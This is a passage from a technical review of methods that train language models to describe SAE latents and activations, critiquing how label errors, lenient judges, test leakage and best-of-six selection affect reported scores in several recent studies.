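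| Same standard as the training labels | 1,000 | 1.6% | 52.3% | 50.6–54.1% |
| Stricter standard, low index numbers | 200 | 2.5% | 80.5% | 78.0–82.0% |
| Stricter standard, whole SAE | 1,000 | 1.2% | 56.1% | 52.9–55.5% |

SAEVerbalizer's scores come from its best configuration, at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B with 48,000 training pairs. Meng and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the scores depend on chance. The fourteen variants give a rough idea, since each is a separate training run with a different prompt, injection position, injection method or injection strength (from 0.1 to 1). On the third test set, the default configuration scored higher than all of them, so its 56.1% may be slightly inflated by chance.

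The judge's criteria are lenient. Two labels match if they are synonyms, if they overlap strongly, if one is a subset or superset of the other, or if they have a strong direct association. "Transport infrastructure" would probably match "suspension bridges", so the test can barely detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. "Lasting, enduring, eternal states" would probably also match "forever", although only "forever" names the word that activates the latent.

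Qwen3-30B both filtered the labels and judged the outputs. It was instructed to reject vague labels when filtering, but when judging it accepts a vague output that includes the reference. Any kind of mistake that it tends to miss can pass the filter and then raise the explainer's score. Meng and colleagues read 50 of the filtered pairs and found the labels generally consistent with the examples, but they report no similar check of the judge's decisions.

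*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* includes such a check. One person looked at 100 pairs of outputs and chose the one in each pair that was closer to its label. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, chose the same output in 64 pairs and the other output in 3. This supports using the judge to rank explainers, but it doesn't show how high a score has to be for a description to be right.

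In this study, label problems explain many of the outputs that scored zero. The researchers attribute 11% of the zeros to the judge, 18% to latents that almost never fire, and only about 27% to ordinary mistakes by the explainer. They conclude that automatic scores may underestimate the explainer. However, they read only outputs that scored zero, so they could find cases where the explainer was better than the label but not cases where it scored well by repeating a wrong label.

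### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that a share *a* of the references is correct, and that a share *r* of the outputs strictly agrees with them. The explainer's accuracy can still vary widely. The table shows the two extremes for 100 latents, with *a* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.6:

| Reference | Output | The output is | Latents, worst case | Latents, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agrees | Correct | 40 | 60 |
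| Correct | Disagrees | Wrong | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong | Agrees | Wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong | Disagrees | Either | 0 | 20, all correct |
| **Correct outputs** | | | **40** | **80** |

Let *x* be the share of latents in the first row. The fourth row then has a share of 1 − *a* − *r* + *x*, so the accuracy is at least *x* and at most 1 − *a* − *r* + 2*x*. Since *x* must lie between max(0, *a* + *r* − 1) and the smaller of *a* and *r*,

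$$\max(0,\,a+r-1)\;\le\;\text{accuracy}\;\le\;1-|a-r|$$

The agreement score is 0.6 both in the worst case, where the explainer has reproduced every wrong reference, and in the best case, where it has corrected all of them. The worst case would be expected if the errors were systematic, while the best case is plausible only for scattered errors.

A higher score doesn't always mean a more accurate explainer. An explainer that agreed with all of these references would be 80% accurate, while a perfectly accurate one would agree with only 80% of them. If *a* and *r* are both 0.5, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the score provides no information about accuracy.

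The bounds assume that every label is either right or wrong, that each latent has only one correct description apart from differences in wording, and that the judge makes no mistakes. If a latent can have two correct descriptions, such as one of its input and one of its effect, an output can disagree with a correct reference and still be right, so the upper bound in the example rises to 1. A lenient judge can make the lower bound too high by counting an overly broad output as agreeing with a correct reference. SAEVerbalizer's 52.3% is therefore not a valid value of *r*.

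Researchers could narrow the range by reading the activating texts for separate random samples of agreements and disagreements. If 85% of the agreeing outputs and 20% of the disagreeing outputs were correct, the accuracy in the example would be 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.59.

### Near-copies in the test set

Meng and colleagues keep every latent in the training set out of the test sets, but they split the latents at random, so a test latent can have a near-copy in the training set. If 40% of test latents had one, and the explainer agreed with the references for 90% of those latents but only 30% of the rest, its overall agreement would be 54%. Near-copies also tend to share label errors, so this leakage can raise agreement without raising accuracy.

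The baseline that copies the label of the most similar training latent helps to measure this effect. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the explainer trained on all the data beat this baseline by 0.17. Close copies should be much rarer with 0.8% of the data, but the explainer's lead grew slightly, to about 0.22. The reported percentages imply scores of about 0.54 for the explainer and 0.32 for the baseline at that size. Meng and colleagues' explainer reached 74% on the low-index test set after 1,500 training pairs. Leakage probably inflates the final scores, but it can't easily explain most of what the explainers learn.

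A stricter test would group latents with similar decoder directions and put each group entirely in the training set or the test set. The groups should span layers, because for Llama the copying baseline did better when it could search all layers instead of only the test latent's layer. Testing on another SAE for the same layer doesn't solve the problem, since the two SAEs may have learned many of the same directions.

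Some latents have similar descriptions but very different directions. SAEVerbalizer described one latent as "lessons learned" and another as "lessons", although the cosine between their directions was only 0.09. A split by direction could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. That would be acceptable, because the explainer couldn't describe the test latent just by noticing that its direction resembles the training latent's.

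### Scores based on activations

Detection, simulation and generation scores compare a description with the latent's activations, so they don't need an answer key. Their main limitation here is that they test when the latent fires, while the explainer receives the latent's decoder direction. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* avoids this mismatch by defining a direction's activation on a token as its dot product with the residual stream. This definition also works for vectors that don't come from an SAE.

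The choice of judge and text writer can still favour the explainer. In the tests by Pepper and colleagues, the same Llama model describes the latent, writes the texts for the generation score and judges the texts for the detection score. A phrase that means something unusual to this model could score well and still mislead a human reader. Using a different model to write and judge the texts would test for this.

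### Shuffled labels and missing vectors

An explainer might also score well because it has learned what labels usually look like. The untrained model is a poor control for this, since it has never seen the labels. There are two better ones:

- **Shuffling the references.** The judge compares each output with the reference of a different latent. The result shows how often typical labels agree by chance.
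- **Shuffling the training labels.** Researchers retrain the explainer after assigning the labels to the wrong latents. It can still learn the style and the most common subjects, but nothing about individual vectors.

Meng and colleagues report neither, but results from their weakest explainer indirectly suggest that chance agreement is low. The explainer was trained on 12,000 pairs from layer 22 of Gemma 3 1B, enough to learn the style of the labels, yet its agreement was only 3.9%, 7.0% and 4.2% on its three test sets. Chance agreement could be higher for SAEs with more repetitive labels.

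A third control removes the vector. SAEVerbalizer always uses the same prompt and greedy decoding, so without a vector it would write the same label every time. Its score would be the share of references that match this label, which could be large in a repetitive collection. McCann's most common label, "plural nouns", covers 14% of his latents. Meng and colleagues' lowest injection strength, 0.01, gave 18.9%, 44.5% and 16.2%, but even a weak vector carries information.

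*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* removes the activation vector in a different task, activation patching, where the explainer predicts the effect of swapping an activation. Qwen3 8B predicted its own outputs exactly in 64.0% of cases when trained with the activation and 59.9% when trained without it, compared with 5.0% before any training. Most of its success therefore came from the text of the question and from training. The study doesn't report the same control for descriptions of SAE latents.

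### Vectors with a known meaning

Researchers can also test an explainer on vectors they create, whose content they already know. Pepper and colleagues made topic vectors by taking the activation at the end of each of 49,637 prompts about Wikipedia topics and subtracting the average over all of them. They scored each of the explainer's descriptions by using a text-embedding model to find the closest topic. With a full-matrix adapter and no tuning of the injection scale, the closest topic was the right one for 82.9% of held-out vectors, compared with 0.04% without training.

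This answer key is much more reliable than one based on SAE labels, but it isn't free of errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the topic descriptions, and some of its descriptions of "Left Ginza", part of the Mandaean scripture, were about a district of Tokyo. Pepper and colleagues removed topics with inconsistent descriptions, less than 1% of the total.

The more serious limit is that the researchers know only what the prompt was about, not what else the model represented while reading it. An explainer could get a perfect score by recovering the prompt, without revealing anything a reader of the prompt didn't already know.

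### Information that is already in the input

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether descriptions of activations contain anything beyond the input text. Neither of the two methods it studies uses SAE labels. Patchscopes injects one activation into a model without finetuning it, while LIT finetunes a model to answer questions about the activations of a whole text.

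The first test used six sets of factual questions from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency. As a control, the model was given the original text and the question, but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average accuracy was 0.64 with the text alone, 0.64 with LIT and 0.38 with Patchscopes. Because the text alone was enough to match the better method, accuracy on these questions can't show that a method reads anything from the activations beyond the input text.

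Next, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama model that received only the reconstructed text averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for LIT at that layer. So an explainer could succeed by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Millicent Li and colleagues finetuned the model under study on biographies of invented people. The explainer had not seen these biographies, so it could learn the facts only from the activations. These are average accuracies over six attributes, such as country and favourite food:

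| Invented facts | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the stereotypes suggested by the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Same attributes, shuffled between people | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT did fairly well when the answer could be guessed from the name and failed when it couldn't. Patchscopes has an advantage in the second row because it produces an answer for every injection layer and needs only one to be correct. The third row may be too hard a test, since an explainer can hardly name an invented food it has never seen. The second row is fairer because it uses ordinary words. But the activations came from the first half of the model's layers, where the model may not yet have retrieved the facts.

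This result suggests another explanation for the experiment in which an adapter found "Plato" in the activations for a question about the author of *The Republic*. The adapter's model might have recovered the book's title from the activation and supplied the author itself. Since the model could give the intermediate answer to every question, a control with access to the text would succeed almost every time. However, simple linear probes found the intermediate answer for 85.6% of the questions, and the adapter found it for 91.0%. A linear probe has much less capacity to recall who wrote a book, so this is some evidence that the activations did contain the author.

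A decoder direction has no input text to recover, but the explainer can still fill gaps with its own knowledge. For instance, it might turn a weak hint of programming into a plausible description of a particular library.

### Does a model explain itself best?

If explainers really use a model's internal information, a model might have an advantage in explaining itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* calls this the privileged access hypothesis and tests it by training different models to explain the same target. These are the similarity scores for SAE latents:

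| Model being explained | Explainer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | 0.76 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 0.77 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.77 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B, with a map fitted to activations | 0.74 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Itself | 0.43 |
| | Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.57 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 |

Wrong labels affect a comparison between explainers less than a single explainer's score, because every explainer is scored against the same answer key. The errors don't cancel out completely, since an explainer that copies the labels' systematic errors more closely will rank higher.

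The results support a weaker claim than the hypothesis. Closely related models explain Llama 3.1 8B as well as it explains itself, and the instruction-tuned Gemma explains the base model much better than the base model explains itself. Success seems to depend on having similar activations, along with some skill at answering. Part of Qwen's deficit may also come from its learned map.

The transfer experiment by Meng and colleagues also counts against a strong form of privileged access. Their 27B explainer did at least as well on the 1B model's latents as the 1B model's own explainer, though it did not match the 4B model's own explainer on the 4B model's latents. But the 27B explainer had twice as many training pairs, and the researchers used the low-index test set to choose when to stop training the map between models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of self-access.

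In activation patching, Qwen3 8B predicted its own outputs better than a trained Llama 3.1 8B did, with 64.0% exact matches against 54.1%. Even without the activation, Qwen scored 59.9%, still higher than Llama with it. When Llama was the target, it scored 45.2% without the activation, while Qwen scored 41.7% with it. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from a model's ability to predict its own behaviour from the text, without reading the injected vector.

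## Can an explainer be more accurate than the labels it learned from?

Agreement with the reference labels can't show whether an explainer is more accurate than those labels, because a description that corrects a wrong label is scored as a mistake. Meng and colleagues evaluate their explainer only by agreement, so their results leave the question open. Hit rates are more useful because they test a description against the latent's own activations. Pepper and colleagues used hit rates to compare their adapters with the labels in the same collection, and theirs is the main positive result so far.

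The researchers trained adapters on Goodfire's labels for Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on 1,000 held-out latents. For each latent, the adapter wrote one description at each of six injection scales, and the researchers kept the one with the highest hit rate. The best adapter reached 69.7%. For a fair comparison, they also entered six candidates per latent from the labels. Goodfire's label repeated six times scored 50.0%, and the label plus five paraphrases by a language model scored 60.4%. With 1,000 latents, the standard error of each figure is at most 1.6 points, so the choice of test latents is unlikely to explain the adapter's lead over either baseline.

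Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) say on their project page that the adapter "outperforms the labels it was trained on". Their results better support the more cautious claim in their lay summary for ICML, that the adapter's descriptions are "sometimes" more accurate than the labels.

### A vague label and three specific descriptions

Their main example is latent #41101, the one for event handlers whose label 50 other latents share. Texts written for that label almost never activate it:

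| Source | Injection scale | Description | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's label | Not applicable | "The assistant should complete a code snippet" | 2% |
| Model without an adapter | 1 | A small hill or mound of earth (shortened) | 0% |
| | 2 | A device or system that detects and reports an event (shortened) | 17% |
| | 3 | A formal meeting or gathering (shortened) | 3% |
| Trained adapter | 1 | "Event listener and callback function definitions in code" | 100% |
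| | 2 | "The code that defines a new event handler or callback function" | 98% |
| | 3 | Code that defines the event handling function (shortened) | 100% |

All three of the adapter's descriptions work, so its success here doesn't depend on picking the best of several attempts. The adapter also clearly adds information that the label lacks. But Goodfire's label is vague rather than false, since some requests to complete a snippet do involve event handlers, and broad labels score very poorly on hit rate. The case shows that an adapter can be more specific than a label, which is easier to believe than that it can identify the right concept when the label names the wrong one. Pepper and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

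### Choosing the best of six

Picking the best of six candidate descriptions raises a method's score in two ways. Part of the gain is real, because some descriptions are better than others and the scorer can identify them. The rest is luck, because the scorer tends to pick candidates that happened to do well on the texts written to test them, which makes the reported score too high.

In an invented example, the generator writes ten texts for each candidate. One method produces the same label six times, with a true hit rate of 40%. The other produces one description with a true hit rate of 80% and five with rates of 10% each.

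| | Same label six times | Six varied descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average true hit rate | 40% | 22% |
| Highest of the six scores, on average | 60% | 80% |
| Score of the chosen candidate on new texts | 40% | 80% |

The repeated label gains 20 points in the second row although all six candidates are identical. Testing the chosen candidate on new texts removes this false gain but leaves the varied method's score intact, because the scorer had picked the good description. The varied method therefore wins easily, even though its average description is much worse.

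Pepper and colleagues now choose a candidate on one set of generated texts, then generate new texts with a different random seed and report the score on those. Under this procedure, entering the same label six times is equivalent to entering it once, so the 50.0% is the label's own hit rate.

Variety alone improves the score on real latents. Paraphrases of the original label raise it from 50.0% to 60.4%, although the model that wrote them only reworded the label and added no information about the latent. Rewording the label and testing the results therefore achieves just over half of the adapter's 20-point lead over the original label.

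Variety isn't enough without training. In the February version of the paper, the model without an adapter also had six scales to choose from but reached only 49.1%, below the repeated label at 54.8%. A trained adapter reached 71.4% in the same comparison.

The adapters have another small advantage. Pepper and colleagues started with twelve scales between 0.1 and 23.3 and used a small subset of latents to find the best six consecutive scales for each method and dataset. They did not tune the paraphrases in a comparable way.

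The 69.7% is thus the hit rate of an adapter combined with a scorer, and a single untested description would probably do worse. In the experiment with capital letters, the adapter's best single scale had a hit rate of 42.8%, while choosing among six scales for each latent and retesting gave 60.7%. Ordinary activations are the main reason for building explainers, but they have no SAE latent to test descriptions against, so anyone who wants one description per vector can't rely on figures that depend on such testing.

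### Two headlines with different baselines

The February version led with a comparison of about 71% with 63%. The abstract of the later version gives 70% and 50%. The lead seems to have grown from 8 points to 20, but the two headlines use different baselines:

| Source of the descriptions | February version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple adapter, α**h** + **b** | **71.4%** | 66.8% |
| Adapter with a low-rank term | 68.3% | **69.7%** |
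| Label plus five paraphrases | **63.4%** | 60.4% |
| Label six times | 54.8% | **50.0%** |

Each headline uses the figures in bold. The best adapter's lead over the paraphrases went from 8.0 to 9.3 points, and its lead over the repeated label went from 16.6 to 19.7. The result is therefore about as strong as before, and most of the apparent growth comes from switching to the repeated label, an easier baseline.

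The February figures were averages of the highest of the six scores, with no retest, so luck inflated them. The repeated label's score fell by 4.8 points in the later version, as expected when all of its apparent variety was noise. The low-rank adapter's score rose slightly, which retesting can't explain. The rise may be chance, or something else may have changed between the versions.

The ranking of the two adapters also reversed. Reporting the better one after seeing the test scores is a mild form of selection too. With the simple adapter instead, the lead over the paraphrases in the later version is 6.4 points, still more than chance would easily produce.

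### Smaller models and other collections

On Gemma 2 9B, the adapters' advantage over the paraphrases disappears. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on labels for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents and tested them on 1,000 held-out latents with the retesting procedure. The best adapter reached 38.9%, which is better than the repeated label (32.6%) but about the same as the label with paraphrases (39.1%).

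The three Gemma adapters are another case in which a lower loss doesn't mean better descriptions:

| Adapter | Loss on new labels | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| α**h** + **b** | 2.008 | 38.9% |
| Full matrix | 1.986 | 37.0% |
| With a low-rank term, rank 64 | 1.879 | 32.8% |

The adapter that predicts the labels best has the lowest hit rate, about the same as the labels' own. One would expect this if the extra parameters mainly reproduce the labels' peculiarities. But three adapters are too few to establish a rule, and on the 70B model the low-rank term raised the hit rate.

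In the February version, results for Llama 3.1 8B were mixed. On Goodfire's latents for this model, the simple adapter and the paraphrases nearly tied, at 62.8% and 62.2%. On Llama Scope's latents, the adapter trained on their labels scored 49.2%, compared with 44.7% for the paraphrases.

The large lead on the 70B model could come from the model's size. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on Wikipedia topics for four Qwen 2.5 models and used each resulting description to search about 50,000 topics. The right topic was among the top 100 results 74% of the time for the 7B model and 85% for the 72B model. When they told the models the topic and asked for a description that avoided its name, the rates were 93% and 98%. The gain from 7B to 72B was therefore larger for describing activations than for describing a known topic, although the second task left little room for improvement.

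Weaker labels are another possible cause. In February, Goodfire's labels had a lower hit rate for the 70B model (54.8%) than for the 8B model (59.0%), so the 70B labels were easier to beat. Training the 70B adapter on better labels would help separate the two explanations.

### More accurate or just narrower?

Detection scores show no such improvement. In the later version, the labels and the adapter with a low-rank term both have an F1 of 0.722 on Llama Scope's latents. In the February version, the repeated label scored slightly higher (0.821) than the best adapter trained on those labels (0.814). Both scores fell by about 0.1 between the versions, probably because luck in the selection had also raised the earlier ones.

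If an adapter only removed errors from its labels, the hit rate and detection score should both improve. A higher hit rate with an unchanged detection score suggests that part of the gain comes from narrower descriptions, which tend to get higher hit rates.

Descriptions become less generic as the scale rises and **b** loses influence, so the six scales give the scorer a range of breadths and make it easy to choose a narrow description. Pepper and colleagues looked at the 20 latents for which detection and generation disagreed most about the best description. For both 70B adapters, the description chosen by hit rate came from a higher scale than the one chosen by detection in 17 of the 20. Paraphrases should all be about as broad as the original label, so choosing among them can't help much when the label is too broad.

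A fairer baseline would be the original label and five more specific versions of it written by a language model. For latent #41101, these might mention snippets about sorting, database queries or event handlers. They would be guesses based only on the label, whereas the adapter could use the vector. If the adapter still scored higher, that would be good evidence that it extracts information the label doesn't contain.

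Pepper and colleagues also choose the description separately for each score. A latent's hit rate and detection score often come from different descriptions, so even good averages on both wouldn't show that any single description is better than the label on both. They argue that choosing separately is an advantage, because a user can pick a broad or a narrow description depending on its purpose. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but testing whether the adapter is more accurate than its labels requires choosing one description per latent in advance and comparing it with the label on both scores.

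### What regression can and can't explain

Pepper and colleagues compare their adapters to regression, which can make predictions closer to the truth than the noisy data points used to fit it. The labelling model writes each label once from a few examples, while the adapter learns from thousands of labels together.

The comparison is easier to assess with numbers in place of words. Let the label of latent *i* be

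$$y_i = m_i + s_i + e_i$$

where *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is the correct value, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is a systematic error that depends on the latent's vector, and *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is a scattered error with variance σ². Suppose a linear regression with *k* parameters can represent *m* + *s* exactly, and we fit it to *n* labels. The average squared errors on those *n* latents are then

$$\text{labels: } \overline{s^2} + \sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{predictions: } \overline{s^2} + \sigma^2\,\frac{k}{n}$$

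With an average *s*² of 4, a σ² of 9, ten parameters and 1,000 labels, the labels have an error of 13 and the predictions an error of 4.09. The regression is much more accurate than its data, but it keeps all of the systematic error. An explainer can likewise be more accurate than its labels and still reproduce all their systematic errors. A high hit rate relative to the labels is therefore no evidence that those errors are gone.

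If the regression is too simple to represent *s*, it may also leave out part of the systematic error, but it may fit the correct values less well. Similarly, simple adapters can't learn exceptions, but they can learn to give vague explanations for everything.

The comparison leaves out what the frozen model contributes. A regression uses only its data, whereas an adapter passes the vector to a language model that may already be able to interpret it. Before any training, one of the model's descriptions of latent #41101 was about a system that detects events, and its full text mentioned computer science. The adapter may have helped the model express this interpretation clearly, rather than deriving the meaning from the labels of similar latents. If so, an explainer can be more accurate than its labels even when they contain little correct information about a latent, provided the model represents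 the concept.

### Trying an adapter on another SAE's latents

Adapters that have never seen a collection's labels provide a useful test, because they can't have learned that collection's errors. Pepper and colleagues had three simple adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on different data, and tested them on latents from two SAEs. These are the hit rates from the February version, which also has the label baselines for both:

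| Source of the descriptions | Llama Scope latents | Goodfire latents |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on Llama Scope labels | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Adapter trained on Goodfire labels | 50.1% | 62.8% |
| Adapter trained on Wikipedia topics | 41.1% | 49.7% |
| The latent's own label, six times | 41.9% | 59.0% |
| The latent's own label plus five paraphrases | 44.7% | 62.2% |

The adapter trained on Goodfire's labels beats Llama Scope's own labels by 8 points and their paraphrases by 5. The adapter trained on Llama Scope's labels does worse than Goodfire's own labels. The Goodfire-trained adapter is at least as good as the other adapter on both collections. If the collections were equally good, we would expect each adapter to have an advantage on its own, so this result supports Pepper and colleagues' suggestion that Goodfire's labels may be better.

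The topic-trained adapter learned from no SAE labels, yet its descriptions of Llama Scope's latents have almost the same hit rate as the latents' own labels. Beating these labels is therefore a modest achievement.

The format of the test may exaggerate the difference between the collections. The generator writes a very short conversation between a user and an assistant, and many of Goodfire's labels describe what the assistant is doing. The generator can use "The assistant is asking for the user's name" almost as an instruction, while "numerical values and measurements", a typical label from the Llama Scope adapter, leaves most of the conversation open. An adapter trained on Goodfire's labels may have this advantage on any latent, which would also fit that adapter's lower detection score on Llama Scope's latents.

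The training vectors also differed, so a cleaner test would be to label the same Llama Scope latents twice, once with each collection's method, and train one adapter on each set of labels.

### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison on the 70B model. The closest outside evidence comes from He and colleagues, who tested several sources of descriptions at two layers in each of three models. One source was Activation Oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues trained to answer questions about activations. By generative accuracy, a form of hit rate, the Activation Oracles did worse than Neuronpedia's default labels at all six layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 31.2% and 21.8%, compared with 33.9% and 27.9% for the labels. This is only weak evidence against the adapter result, because Activation Oracles learn mainly from other tasks, but it shows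 that a model trained to read activations can still do worse than ordinary labels.

SAEExplainer, built by He and colleagues, beat the default labels at every layer. But they trained it further on activation scores after it had learned from the labels, so its success doesn't show what an explainer can gain from labels alone.

Their results also suggest that an explainer that beats its training labels may still be worse than labels a stronger model could write from the activating texts. Labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had higher generative accuracy than the default labels at all six layers, by 3 to 22 points. Four of the six gains were about 19 points or more, similar to the 70B adapter's lead over Goodfire's labels, though the two studies use different models and tests. For the 70B latents, Pepper and colleagues compare their adapters with Goodfire's labels and paraphrases of them, so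 even their best result may be worse than a stronger model's labels.

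## What reduces the inherited errors?

Better labelling, for instance by a stronger model or an agent that tests its own hypotheses, removes errors before they reach the explainer. Researchers who have to use existing labels can discard the doubtful ones, or use them only for initial training and then train the explainer on measured activations. Others can train on something other than SAE labels, such as texts whose content they know. Each option has its own systematic bias.

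### Filtering out doubtful labels

Meng and colleagues filtered Neuronpedia's labels before training SAEVerbalizer. For each labelled latent, they collected up to 12 of its most strongly activating texts and kept at most 18 tokens on either side of the strongest one. They marked that token, along with any stretch of text that reached 60% of its activation. Qwen3-30B then judged three things:

- **Consistency**, from 1 to 5, is how far the marked tokens have the same meaning or role in every text. In the first stage, the instructions tell the judge to ignore the label for this score.
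- **Specificity**, from 1 to 5, is how precisely the label describes a single pattern.
- **Coverage** is the share of texts in which the label fits the marked token.

A label had to pass both stages to enter the training set:

| | Texts | Consistency | Specificity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Up to 12 | At least 3 | At least 3 | At least 75% |
| Second stage, for training | Up to 8 | At least 4 | At least 4 | At least 87.5% |
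| Second stage, for the stricter test sets | Up to 8 | 5 | 5 | At least 87.5% |

With a full set of texts, the label must fit 9 of 12 in the first stage and 7 of 8 in the second. The consistency score should remove latents that have no pattern, even if their labels sound convincing. Under the instructions, similar topics don't count as consistency, and a label such as "sentence endings" normally gets at most 2 for specificity.

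Only 11.5% of the latents in the audit had both a clear pattern and an accurate label, which makes filtering hard. If the filter passed 60% of these and 2% of the others, about 8.7% of all latents would pass, which fits the 5–10% that passed at the audited layer. A fifth of the passing labels would still be faulty, or 11% if the filter passed only 1% of the others.

Meng and colleagues manually checked 50 passing pairs but didn't report how many errors they found. Even if all 50 had been sound, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. They also didn't train an explainer on unfiltered labels for comparison, so it is unclear how much the filter helped.

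Some errors will pass because the judge gets only the texts that activate a latent most strongly, so it can't detect that a latent for buffers also responds weakly to "Buffy". It also gets no texts on which the latent is inactive, so it might accept "stop" as the label of a latent that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop".

Filtering also takes a lot of computation. For an SAE with 262,000 latents, the first stage involves up to 116 million tokens of example text, not counting the instructions. Filtering leaves fewer labels too, which makes them easier for an explainer with many parameters to memorise.

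Training and testing an explainer only on clean latents also leaves its accuracy on the rest unknown. If 10% of latents pass the filter and the explainer describes 52% of those correctly, its accuracy over the whole SAE could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The true figure is probably near the lower end, since most of the other latents have no pattern that a short description could capture. The training data contains no examples where the right answer is "no clear pattern", so the explainer will probably describe these latents as confidently as the others.

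Researchers could keep some patternless latents in the training set, with "no pattern" as the target answer. They could also test the explainer on a random sample of unfiltered latents and check the descriptions by hand. Meng and colleagues drew one such sample, but they used it only to look for examples.

### Training on measured activations

He and colleagues train SAEExplainer first on labels and then on activations. The explainer is an instruction-tuned version of the model under study. In the first stage, it receives a latent's decoder direction after its second layer and learns to produce Neuronpedia's default label for that latent. This stage uses 10,000 to 40,000 latents, depending on the model and layer.

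He and colleagues then take 5,000 or 10,000 latents that the explainer has not seen and sample six descriptions of each. A second language model writes four short texts for every description. They run these texts through the model under study and score each description by the latent's highest activation on any of its four texts.

The description with the highest score becomes the preferred one. The rejected one is the best of those that score at least 15% lower, so that the explainer has to learn a fairly fine distinction. In an invented example, the latent fires on structures that carry traffic over or under an obstacle:

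| Description | Highest activation in four texts | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| "Suspension bridges" | 20 | Preferred |
| "The Golden Gate Bridge" | 18 | Unused, too close to the best |
| "Bridges, tunnels and aqueducts" | 16 | Rejected |
| "Transport infrastructure" | 9 | Unused |
| "San Francisco" | 6 | Unused |
| "Engineering terms" | 0 | Unused |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training on pairs of better and worse answers, then minimises

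$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here *y*<sub>*w*</sub> is the preferred description, *y*<sub>*l*</sub> the rejected one, and σ the logistic function. π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability under the explainer and π<sub>ref</sub> the probability under a frozen copy from the start of the round. The two probabilities are equal at first, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred description and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Neuronpedia's wording does not directly enter this loss, because the explainer wrote both descriptions. For a second round, He and colleagues sample new descriptions from the improved explainer, usually for the same latents.

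They tested the result on 300 held-out latents per layer. Generative accuracy is the share of texts written for a description that reach half of the latent's highest recorded activation:

| Model and layer | Default labels | Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
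| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

The gain over the default labels is large in every case. The lead over Claude's labels is less certain, especially on Llama, where it is under three points. In a test at another layer, four runs with different seeds varied by about two points, from 39.8% to 41.9%.

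Most of the improvement seems to come from the activations. On layer 15 of Llama, the first round of DPO raised the score on the input test by 20.3 points, and the second raised it further, to 68.0%. The score after initial training must therefore have been below 48%, lower than the default labels' 49.0%. In this system, imitating the labels apparently did not improve on them.

He and colleagues also tested the descriptions with three people. For each of 50 latents, the participants read a description and two similar texts, then chose which text activated the latent strongly. The other text did not activate it at all. They were right 87% of the time with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 81% with Claude's and 62% with the default labels. This is useful evidence because no language model wrote texts to fit the description, although the test again covers only strong activations.

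The procedure takes roughly ten hours on one A100 GPU for the 8B and 9B models, and about twice as long for the 27B model. Most of this time is spent building the preference pairs, because each round needs 120,000 texts for 5,000 latents.

### When the activation score is itself flawed

In the invented example, DPO makes the accurate description less likely relative to one that is too narrow. If the latent responds most strongly to suspension bridges, four texts about them are more likely to produce a very high activation than four texts spread over bridges, tunnels and aqueducts. The score, like other generation scores, also does not measure recall. Because every latent is scored by the same rule, the bias toward narrow descriptions is systematic.

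Some evidence of this trade-off comes from He and colleagues. When they increased the number of descriptions per latent from two to six and then to ten, generative accuracy kept rising while the output test score kept falling. They conclude that selecting for maximum activation captures less of a latent's broader meaning.

Another problem is that a long list of terms helps the text writer even if most of them are irrelevant, because the resulting sentence is likely to contain the right trigger. For feature 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the latent for the Dart programming language, SAEExplainer's description mentions Dart, its core library, a particular file from the Flutter toolkit, the "Zone" class, "async" and "Future". The test sentence combines all of these, so its activation of 135.5 doesn't show which of them matter. Researchers could find the trigger by testing each term separately,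 along with sentences about Dart that contain none of them. SAEExplainer's description is still a clear improvement on Neuronpedia's vague label.

DPO can also only choose among descriptions the explainer already produces. If 90% of its descriptions of a latent contain an inherited error, the chance that all six samples contain it is 53%, assuming the samples are independent. At 99%, the chance is 94%. He et al. discard a latent if its best description scores below a fixed threshold, so the latents with the worst descriptions often contribute nothing to the correction.

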